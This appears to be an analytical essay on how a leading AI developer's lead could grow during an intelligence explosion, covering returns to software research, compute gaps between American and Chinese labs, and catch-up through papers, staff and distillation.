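The leader is three months ahead in every row of the table. It goes from being 1.25 times as good as its rival to four times as good, even though neither developer sabotages the other and the rival makes the same discoveries in the same order. For other values of e, the ratio is the one in the table raised to the power 1/e. Ord mentions this widening as one of the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all contest more likely.

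The same calculation applies to countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts with economies of different sizes that all follow Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's initial output. This is the e = 1 curve again, and a larger starting size has the same effect as an earlier start. A country that has 25% more output than its rival and is a year from its blow-up date is in the same position as the leader in the table's top row. If growth is exponential instead, an American economy eight times the size of the British one will stay eight times the size as long as both grow at the same rate.

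When AI capability grows exponentially, a developer with a constant time lead stays ahead of its rival by a constant ratio. If capability doubles once a year, a three-month lead makes the leader's system about 1.19 times as capable as the rival's. With ten doublings a year, the ratio is about 5.7. A higher growth rate therefore means a larger ratio, but for a given time lead the ratio widens only while the growth rate is rising.

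The growth rate can rise without capability becoming infinite on any date. Ord gives the example of an AI that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. On that path, a leader three months ahead of a rival would be 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3, or about 1.7, times as capable as the rival at the end of the third month. If the pattern continued, the leader would be nearly 3.4 times as capable at the end of the sixth month, so its lead would nearly double in three months.

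The practical meaning of these ratios depends on what A measures. If A is efficiency, a ratio of 4 means that the leader can run four times as many equally able AI researchers on the same chips. It does not mean that the leader's AI is four times as intelligent or scores four times as high on a benchmark. Ord notes that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of winning, and a constant difference in Elo is a constant ratio in those odds. To judge whether it can still defend itself, a rival has to find out what the leader can do with the extra capability, which it cannot learn by choosing a different scale.

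### When the acceleration ends

Ord argues that the curve will almost certainly flatten before the blow-up date, and how it flattens determines what happens to the lead. He defines the generation time as the time needed to find an improvement, build it into a new AI system and put that system to work. He proves that capability can reach a blow-up date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, and he considers it highly unlikely that this time could get arbitrarily close to zero. A developer might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more.

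If a generation of models takes about three months, a three-month lead is roughly one generation. If the generation time fell to nine days, the same lead would be ten generations. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes a fast exponential, provided each generation still improves the AI by a similar percentage. The ratio of the leader's capability to that of trailing developers then stays constant.

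Capability itself might also stop rising. Suppose in the earlier example that it cannot go above 12, the level the leader reaches a month before its blow-up date. When the leader gets there, the rival is at 3. The rival then reaches 4 after one month, 6 after two and 12 after three. The leader's time lead is three months throughout, but its capability advantage is gone once the rival reaches 12.

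If both limits apply, Ord expects growth to follow roughly this sequence: exponential while people do the research, accelerating as AI takes over, exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally levelling off. With capability doubling once a year at the start, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.19 times as capable as its rival. If the acceleration makes research ten times as fast, that ratio climbs to 5.7. It stays there during the fast exponential, then falls to 1 as the rival reaches the ceiling too. If the fast exponential lasted a decade, the rival could be far less capable for all of that time, despite never being more than three months behind.

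A ceiling brings the two developers level only if both face the same one. Ord lists factors that could set the ceiling, including the available chips, the training data and the limits of neural networks as a method. A leader with better chips may have a higher ceiling than its rival. A leader that finds a new method may get past the old ceiling and accelerate again while its rival is still approaching that ceiling.

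The leader could also use the interval to gain an advantage that would last even after the rival caught up in AI. Davidson suggested in his exchange with Kokotajlo that once an intelligence explosion fizzled out, a trailing country would get access to roughly equal AI and might still have years to catch up industrially. Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to overlap with the intelligence explosion, so a six-month lead in AI could already have become a lead in factories and robots by then.

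### Several developers at once

This section has so far treated each developer's growth as independent of the others'. Forethought objects to that assumption in its own model because countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the rest of the world traded freely within itself, it would behave like one economy three times as large, and on the e = 1 curve it would pull ahead. To outgrow everyone else, a country or trading bloc would therefore need more than half of the world's output. Trailing AI developers that pooled their research could gain in the same way. In his original essay, Kokotajlo doubted that such coalitions would form easily and added that a successful one would just be another project that might come to dominate.

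Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models what happens when developers share only some of their progress. He begins with a single developer and asks whether a small improvement in its AI leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next round. The answer depends on a feedback ratio,

R = χa / σ.

The recursive gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. The fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system is χ, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. Improvements amplify from round to round if the ratio R = aχ/σ is above 1, and die away if it is below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and σ starts at 2, so R starts at 0.75. It rises slightly above 1 as more of the gains survive, then falls again as research gets harder.

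For several developers, Burtsev replaces the single ratio with a matrix K. Each diagonal entry gives the strength of a developer's own feedback. The other entries give the transfers, or how much a gain at one developer raises the later progress of another. The largest eigenvalue of K is the overall feedback ratio, and gains amplify across the group if it is above 1. For instance, if two developers each have a feedback ratio of 0.8 and each transfers 0.4 to the other, the overall ratio is 1.2, so together they can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

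Burtsev simulates three arrangements. In the closed one, laboratories share little with each other, and the leading laboratory's own feedback ratio starts at exactly 1. In the open one, every developer's ratio starts below 1, but developers share a great deal. In the global one, rival blocs put in more effort but share unevenly and absorb each other's advances slowly. He records when the first developer in each group reaches two capability levels, which he labels artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI).

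| Arrangement | Research effort | Feedback delay | First to AGI | First to ASI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 years | 16.53 years | 6.13 years |
| Open | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 years | 12.58 years | 2.82 years |
| Global | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 8.97 years | 13.42 years | 4.45 years |

Burtsev describes all the parameters of the three arrangements as illustrative, and he assumes that AGI and ASI lie 50% and 80% of the way from today's capability to the limit of the current approach, so these results are not forecasts. Comparing the closed and open arrangements still helps explain the model. The open group reaches both levels sooner, although it puts in less effort, waits longer for each improvement to take effect and has no developer with a feedback ratio as high as the closed leader's. Sharing more than makes up for these disadvantages, at least in the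 amount Burtsev chose.

However, the crossing times describe only the first developer to reach ASI, so they do not measure the gap between developers. The second developer in the open group might reach ASI a week or five years after the first. Burtsev does report that the developers in the closed arrangement gradually diverge, but finding the time lead would require the dates on which each developer crosses the same level.

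A small example with the same kind of matrix shows how sharing could affect the gap. The leader's own feedback ratio is 1, the rival's is 0.6, and each starts with one unit of extra capability. In every round, the rival also receives 0.4 of the leader's gain, and the leader receives 0.1 of the rival's. Both developers' gains eventually grow by about 8% a round, with the rival's at about 83% of the leader's. The rival keeps up fairly well, even though its gains would shrink each round if it relied only on its own feedback.

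If the leader cuts off the rival but continues to benefit from the rival's work, the rival's gains shrink by 40% a round and soon vanish. The leader's gains grow at first but level off at 25% above where they started, because the rival contributes less and less. Secrecy therefore makes the leader's relative advantage much larger but stops its gains from continuing to grow. A leader might accept that trade if it cares more about staying ahead than about absolute capability. With a feedback ratio well above 1, the leader would lose little by cutting off the rival.

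### When the time lead itself grows

In the cases where the rival follows the leader's own curve, the time lead cannot grow. It grows if the rival goes through the same levels of capability more slowly than the leader did. Being slower than the leader is today is not enough, since any trailing developer on an accelerating path is slower in that sense. If the leader passed through a given level at pace p and the rival passes through it at pace q, each small step dA adds

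dA/q − dA/p

to the time lead. The sum is positive when q is smaller than p, and negative when the rival is the faster of the two.

The most obvious reason for a rival to be slower is that it has less compute. Suppose a chip shortage makes it progress at half the leader's pace at every level. Each step that took the leader one month then takes the rival two, so the rival falls another month behind for every month of the leader's acceleration. If the rival starts six months behind and the acceleration lasts eleven months, the lead grows to seventeen months. At a tenth of the leader's pace, the rival would fall a further nine months behind every month, which is how the leader that accelerates alone extends a three-month lead to 57 months in half a year.

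A long takeoff can produce a long time lead, but a faster one leaves less time for that lead to grow. The same half-speed rival would lose only two months if the acceleration lasted two months, but each of those months would represent a much larger difference in capability. A short takeoff can therefore produce a large capability lead while barely changing the time lead.

A rival with the same chips could still be slower if it had less outside help. When the leading companies stop publishing, as they do in Kokotajlo's scenario, a trailing developer may get fewer new ideas at a given level of capability than the leader did at that level. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo's correction, also lists advantages of being in front. A known leader attracts talent and investment more easily, a popular product can bring in data to improve it, and large companies sometimes lobby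 for regulations that keep competitors out. Each of these lengthens the time lead if it speeds the leader up or slows the rival down at the same level of capability. Going second has offsetting advantages, such as knowing which methods worked and being able to buy or copy the results.

Delay in using AI for research has the same effect as a shortage of chips. In the example of two developers that accelerate privately, suppose the rival reaches the necessary level three months after the leader but spends another two months deciding whether to trust AI with its research. In those two months it makes as much progress as the leader made in six days. Once both work at the new pace, the leader is 4.8 months ahead instead of three, which equals 48 months of progress at the old pace instead of 30.

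## How strong the research feedback is, and who has the compute for it

How far a leader can pull away once its AI systems do the research depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next and how many chips the leader has to run those systems. The usual measure of the first factor is r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the programs built around a model.

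Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains r with a toy model. A developer has a fixed stock of chips, enough to run one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the developer has learned how to run the same researcher on half the computing power, so the chips can now run two.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers each later doubling takes. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down because the problems get harder faster than the workforce grows. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, the second takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month. Each doubling then takes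 three quarters as long as the one before, and in theory infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

The tipping point is where each doubling needs exactly twice as much research as the last, which corresponds to an r of 1. In general, the research needed for a doubling grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time, while the workforce grows by a factor of 2. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r − 1)

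times as long as the previous one. With an r of 0.7 it takes 35% longer, and with an r of 3 it takes 37% less time. This is the same condition as in Ord's equation, where e equals 1 − 1/r if researchers never duplicate each other's work.

The value of r also determines what happens to a lead. Suppose a rival with the same chips automates its research three months after the leader, at the same level of software, and makes no progress before then. Suppose also that the first doubling takes each developer a month, a figure Forethought uses for illustration.

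| r | Leader's efficiency relative to the rival's after 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.7 | 5.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 2 | 68 times | No finite answer |

If r is below 1, the advantage of automating first is greatest on the day the rival starts and then fades. If r is above 1, the advantage keeps growing until something outside the model stops it. With an r of 2, the leader's efficiency becomes infinite in the equation after about three and a half months, so some other limit would decide the outcome in the last row.

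However, a low r gives the rival only limited reassurance. With an r of 0.7, the leader's software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in the first ten months. An r below 1 means that the rate of improvement slows over time, but a rival that has to defend itself in month three faces much the same problem as it would with an r of 1.

### Estimating r from history

People have been improving software for decades, so researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI did this for several fields, using the number of researchers as its measure of effort in image recognition. Forethought reports the central estimates:

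| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean logic problems | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to today's AI, and its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested a value at least as high for language models. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson get 4 by dividing a 28% annual improvement in efficiency by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They advise treating that estimate especially cautiously.

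Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates twice. The historical figures mostly measure how little compute developers need to train a system to a fixed standard. They leave out many improvements made after training and most new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission could make the estimates too low by up to a factor of two, and arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4. But researchers made all of this progress while their supply of chips was growing. To allow for a fixed supply, Eth and Davidson lower the range to 0.5 to 2.

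The middle of the final range is 1, so the range is compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown. The last adjustment matters as much as any of the measurements, but it is a judgement, because nobody has observed a leading developer doing research for years without buying more chips.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden guessed there was about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. Three years' progress in one would be a serious problem for a rival six months behind, but it is much slower than Bostrom's takeoff of days or weeks.

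### Harder ideas and scarce experiments

The value of r already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, but r itself will also fall as the easy ideas run out. A fixed stock of chips can support only so much capability, and r is zero at that limit. Forethought sees no particular reason to expect the limit to be just above the first systems that can replace human researchers. Human abilities vary widely, and developers will probably train those first systems with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

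Past estimates of r may still be too high for a developer with fixed chips. Each larger generation of computers let researchers try methods at a new scale, where the first discoveries are often the easiest. A developer that stays at one scale soon runs out of these easy discoveries.

The other constraint is that AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. If the chips can support only a hundred useful experiments a month, a million researchers will spend most of the month waiting. Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around this. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers with plenty of time to think can catch errors beforehand and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. They can also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from runs that used less than a thousandth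 of the computing power.

The extrapolation works less well if the best methods pay off only at large scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. They illustrate an extreme version with the rule

C = min(A, T) × T,

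where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute available for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer buys more chips. An automated research team could then produce years' worth of good ideas that its owner had no means of using.

But the same evidence has a less worrying explanation. Developers expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that would suit larger systems. If their chip supply stopped growing, they might look for other methods and find them. Economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily research labour can replace experimental compute, using changes in the relative price of the two. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the results were inconclusive.

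Training time is a third, weaker limit. A developer that makes training 30 times as efficient could use a tenfold gain to build a better system and the remaining threefold gain to finish training sooner. Eth and Davidson expect long training runs to delay an intelligence explosion more than prevent one.

### The whole feedback loop today

An r above 1 is enough for acceleration only if AI does all the research. People still do much of it, so Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now. They trace it in three steps: research improves the algorithms, better algorithms make the AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. Each step has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the result when the input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities. If it is above 1, the acceleration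 sustains itself without more people or chips.

Because the steps multiply, one weak step can undo two strong ones. For example, high returns to research add little to the feedback if the resulting systems are barely more useful to researchers than the old ones.

The first elasticity is the return to research, which is essentially r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, Epoch's data imply that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%, if capability is measured as e raised to the power of a model's ECI score. Almost no direct evidence exists for the third, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the product of the three to exceed 1. One more ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more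 than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

To roughly estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The two are 16 points apart. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Towards the end, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56. The gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

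Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering speeds up only the part of research that depends on labour. If the true gain were twofold, the product would fall to about 0.28.

The estimate of the return to research could instead be too low. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3 times a year to 10 times a year. At 10 times a year, with unchanged growth in research effort, the first elasticity is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the product rises to about 1.2. Changing this one contested input therefore reverses the conclusion if the fourfold figure is right, but not if the true gain was twofold. The calculation is useful for identifying what to measure, but it is weak evidence that the loop is safely below the threshold.

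Another way to estimate the third elasticity takes compute into account. Older estimates imply that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more AI researchers. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running those researchers. If r is 1, that share would have to exceed half for the product to pass 1, even at the top of the range. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but it was probably small until recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that the budget share is rising fast.

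For that reason, Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is strengthening. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over sixteen points probably understates the value of the latest one. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Fast progress in a narrow field

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps with AI research, from the broad capability that matters to the wider economy. The loop in which AI improves algorithms needs only narrow capability, so it could accelerate while the systems remained mediocre at work that is harder to check or for which there is little data.

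Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall. If training a model takes two equally costly processes and AI can improve only one of them, even making that one free would only halve the total cost. Some components also have little room to improve. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. A leader may therefore have a spurt that looks like the start of an explosion but ends within months, which would make it hard for rivals to judge how urgently they need to react.

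Even a narrow acceleration should worry a rival, although broad capability matters more for replacing a whole workforce. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains in fields where a computer can easily check the answer, such as software and mathematics. Success in attacking software is also quick to check, because the attacker either gets in or does not. A leader could therefore pull far ahead in cyber operations while its systems were still ordinary at running a factory.

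### What the laboratories report

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research is now done by AI. Each company measured its own staff and systems.

Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and found that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Claude either worked together with people or led in more than 90% of the work, and was fully autonomous in none of it.

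The share rose remarkably fast, from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also doubled the speed of the roughly 64% of tasks it shares with people, research would go about 2.4 times as fast, and the last 10% would take almost a quarter of the new total time. Time spent on supervision would lower these figures. The index is compatible with anything from a modest improvement to a large one, and only a measure of finished research would show which.

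Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data comparable to what its own staff have. That would let the evaluators check the index. It could also let rival companies and governments learn of a private speed-up earlier than they would from any product launch.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its target of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The term means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

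Under the definition, people choose the problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes several agents working in parallel on limited parts of a job after people have decided what needs doing. Another OpenAI figure, 3.1 agent workdays, measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

Companies have commercial reasons to make such numbers sound impressive, but they sometimes publish warnings alongside them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post at the same time about the growing dangers of faster progress. Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules.

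Earlier evidence points the same way and has similar gaps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later, but reproducing a result is much easier than finding one worth publishing. A more direct test of research judgement compared Claude's decisions about what to do next with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the models Anthropic released in 2025. METR's survey was independent of the companies but relied on technical workers' own estimates that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

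Together, the figures make it very likely that AI was speeding up research at the leading companies in 2026, but they do not establish that the acceleration was self-sustaining. They also come from only two companies, so they provide little evidence of how much a trailing developer's research has sped up, which one would need to know as well to predict the gap.

### Chips as a research workforce

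While people do the research, a developer with few chips can partly compensate by hiring more researchers. Once AI does the research, the researchers run on chips as well as their experiments, so a developer short of compute is also short of researchers. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its research and engineering at any one time. A developer with the same software and a tenth of the compute could run about 3,000 if it used the same share of its chips for them.

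A tenfold gap in compute is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of the leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Spending is an imperfect guide to the number of chips because prices differ between countries and suppliers, but these differences probably don't explain most of a tenfold gap.

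Epoch's figures also imply that OpenAI spent more than Anthropic, but Anthropic still took the lead more than once. A twofold or threefold gap between the largest American companies would be a much smaller obstacle than the one the Chinese developers face. The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months. If a rival's stock grows at that rate, the rival needs seven months to reach the current stock of a leader with twice as many chips, and nearly two years to reach that of a leader with ten times as many.

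Most of a developer's research compute goes to experiments. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Estimates of a model's training cost therefore leave out most of the cost of learning how to train it, and can make a trailing developer look closer to self-sufficient than it is.

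A trailing developer might try to make up for having less compute with better ideas, but Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute find new methods faster overall. Having little compute does force them to be economical, and DeepSeek has invented cheaper methods that others admire. They also lose less when a risky training run fails, because their runs are smaller. But the leaders can test more ideas, and they can test them at the scale where they will be used. They also pay better. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, neither of which was short of chips, developed modern language models, the laws that predict how such models improve with scale, and the first reasoning models.

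Developers with little compute can also copy methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch guesses that this training shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several, but doesn't close it.

### A tenfold compute gap, worked through

In a simple example, both developers have automated their research and start with identical software, but the leader has ten times as many chips. Neither buys more chips or learns anything from the other. The value of r is 1, and the leader's first doubling of efficiency takes a month. The rival has a tenth of the research effort, so its first doubling takes ten months.

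If the compute bottleneck is weak, doubling software efficiency doubles useful research effort, because the additional AI researchers find ways to run experiments with less compute. If it is strong, experiments always need as much compute as before and additional researchers have nothing to do, so each developer's research effort stays fixed. The table includes a second rival with half the leader's chips and sets every developer's initial software efficiency to 1.

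| Efficiency after ten months | Leader | Rival with half the chips | Rival with a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak bottleneck | 1,024 | 32 | 2 |
| Strong bottleneck | 11 | 6 | 2 |

After ten months, the leader is 512 times as efficient as the smaller rival if the bottleneck is weak, but only 5.5 times as efficient if it is strong. With a strong bottleneck, the ratio can never exceed ten.

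The strength of the bottleneck makes no difference to the time lead, because a strong bottleneck slows both developers in the same proportion and leaves the rival just as short of chips. With a strong or a weak bottleneck, the smaller rival needs 100 months to do what the leader did in ten, so it reaches the leader's present level 90 months later. The rival with half the chips needs 20 months, which puts it ten months behind.

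The rival's best response also depends on how much the need for experiments slows research. If this bottleneck is weak, better software can make up for having fewer chips. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips that starts with ten times more efficient software can run as many AI researchers as the leader, and it keeps pace from then on if it finds further improvements as easily. If the bottleneck is strong, the additional researchers would have to wait for experiments too. The rival would then need more chips, or results from someone who has them. Skeptics of an intelligence explosion are right that scarce experiments would limit how far ahead a leader could get, but the same scarcity would make it harder for a developer with little compute to catch up through better software.

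The example's least realistic assumption is that the number of chips is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues add a second feedback loop to their model, in which better AI brings in money that pays for chips and data. They expect this loop to work more slowly than the research loop. It favours the leader if customers pay for the best system, but much of the money at AI companies has come from investors, who may also back a promising rival.

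Epoch AI weakly guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers had not changed much by April 2026. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the following two to three years, because American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold back Chinese companies. After that, the forecast depends on how quickly China learns to make its own chips. Epoch also expects leaders to use more and more of their best AI systems for research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

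## How trailing developers catch up, and how a leader can stop them

A developer that is short of chips doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's research, because much of what the leader learns reaches its rivals. When one company's progress makes another more capable, economists call it a spillover. Rivals can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, work out its methods for themselves, train on its model's answers, use the model as a research assistant, or steal the model itself.

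All of this takes time, and in a fast takeoff a delay of a few months would leave the rival much further behind than it does today. The rival would then benefit most from copying methods that take very little time or that speed up as the leader does.

### Papers, open models and people

Rivals can read a published method on the day it appears, but they usually have to train a new model to use it. Epoch AI assumes that a training run takes three months, and the leader makes further progress in that time. The leader also reads its rivals' papers, which reduces the advantage trailing developers get from publication. An economics paper that Epoch cites found that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor measure of capability, but Epoch doubts that an effect of this size could make up for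 a tenfold shortage of compute.

An open-weight model also spares rivals most of the training, because they can download it and build on it. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that did the first stage of training its Inkling model independently, then used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the same use of GPT and Claude. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to learn increasingly from open models, partly because these models are easier to modify.

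However, nobody can download the leader's best model if the leader keeps it closed. Open weights mostly help developers reach the level of the best open model, which was months behind the leader's. The supply of open models may also shrink, since Alibaba already keeps its best models closed and other Chinese developers seem to be moving the same way.

Staff who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which expensive experiments failed, and this can save a rival months of work. Epoch notes that researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, which has much less compute, but that researchers also move in the other direction. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

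If progress were ten times as fast, a researcher who spent six months between jobs would arrive having missed what used to be five years of progress. If AI systems had done most of the work, the researcher might not have understood all of it. A short hint about which approach works could still be very valuable to a rival whose own AI could fill in the details.

### Knowing that something is possible

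A rival can also learn a lot just from knowing that the leader succeeded. Before a breakthrough, a developer has to decide whether an idea deserves a large share of its chips. Afterwards, rivals know the idea works and can put their best people on it.

For example, within seven months of the release of the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to it. The academics knew the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or training methods, which became public only on the day they published their own paper. By Epoch's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch also estimates that the academics used about half as much computation.

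Reasoning models spread in a similar way. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train R1, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many, 4 × 10²⁵. That guess assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and the extra training took little computation. Epoch also heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the basic method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before the announcement, so the real delay was longer.

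Even these fast imitations would be slow compared with a leader whose research had sped up tenfold. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after o1-preview, and in that time such a leader would make as much progress as it used to make in about 43 months. A rival with strong AI of its own could search for the missing details faster, but it would still need chips for the experiments and time for the training run. The leader could also delay the search by keeping its success secret.

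### Training on the leader's answers

The fastest way to copy a model's abilities without stealing the model is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The rival sends the stronger model many tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The rival can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term used to mean only training one model to match the probabilities that another assigns to its possible outputs. Rivals usually see only the final text, so their version is closer to ordinary training on machine-written data.

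DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work by using R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. It needed only about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the table, active parameters are the learned numbers a model uses for each token. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
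|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME, so MATH alone would overstate how much of R1's ability DeepSeek transferred to it.

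Epoch therefore looked for cases in which a distilled model did well across many tasks. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other techniques too, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. In another case, people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of direct comparisons, although OpenAI's mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

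Based on this patchy evidence, Epoch guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. If the gain were fourfold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be in about the same position as one with 40% of it. That would help the developer approach the level of the model it learned from, but would help less in surpassing it. To reason well in many settings, a model usually also has to learn from its own trial and error, which requires the developer to build practice tasks and pay for the training.

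### What the accusations establish

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models after R1 came out in early 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic made more detailed accusations in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it had traced some of the accounts to particular researchers.

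In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused the same three companies again, along with Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
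| Zhipu AI | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
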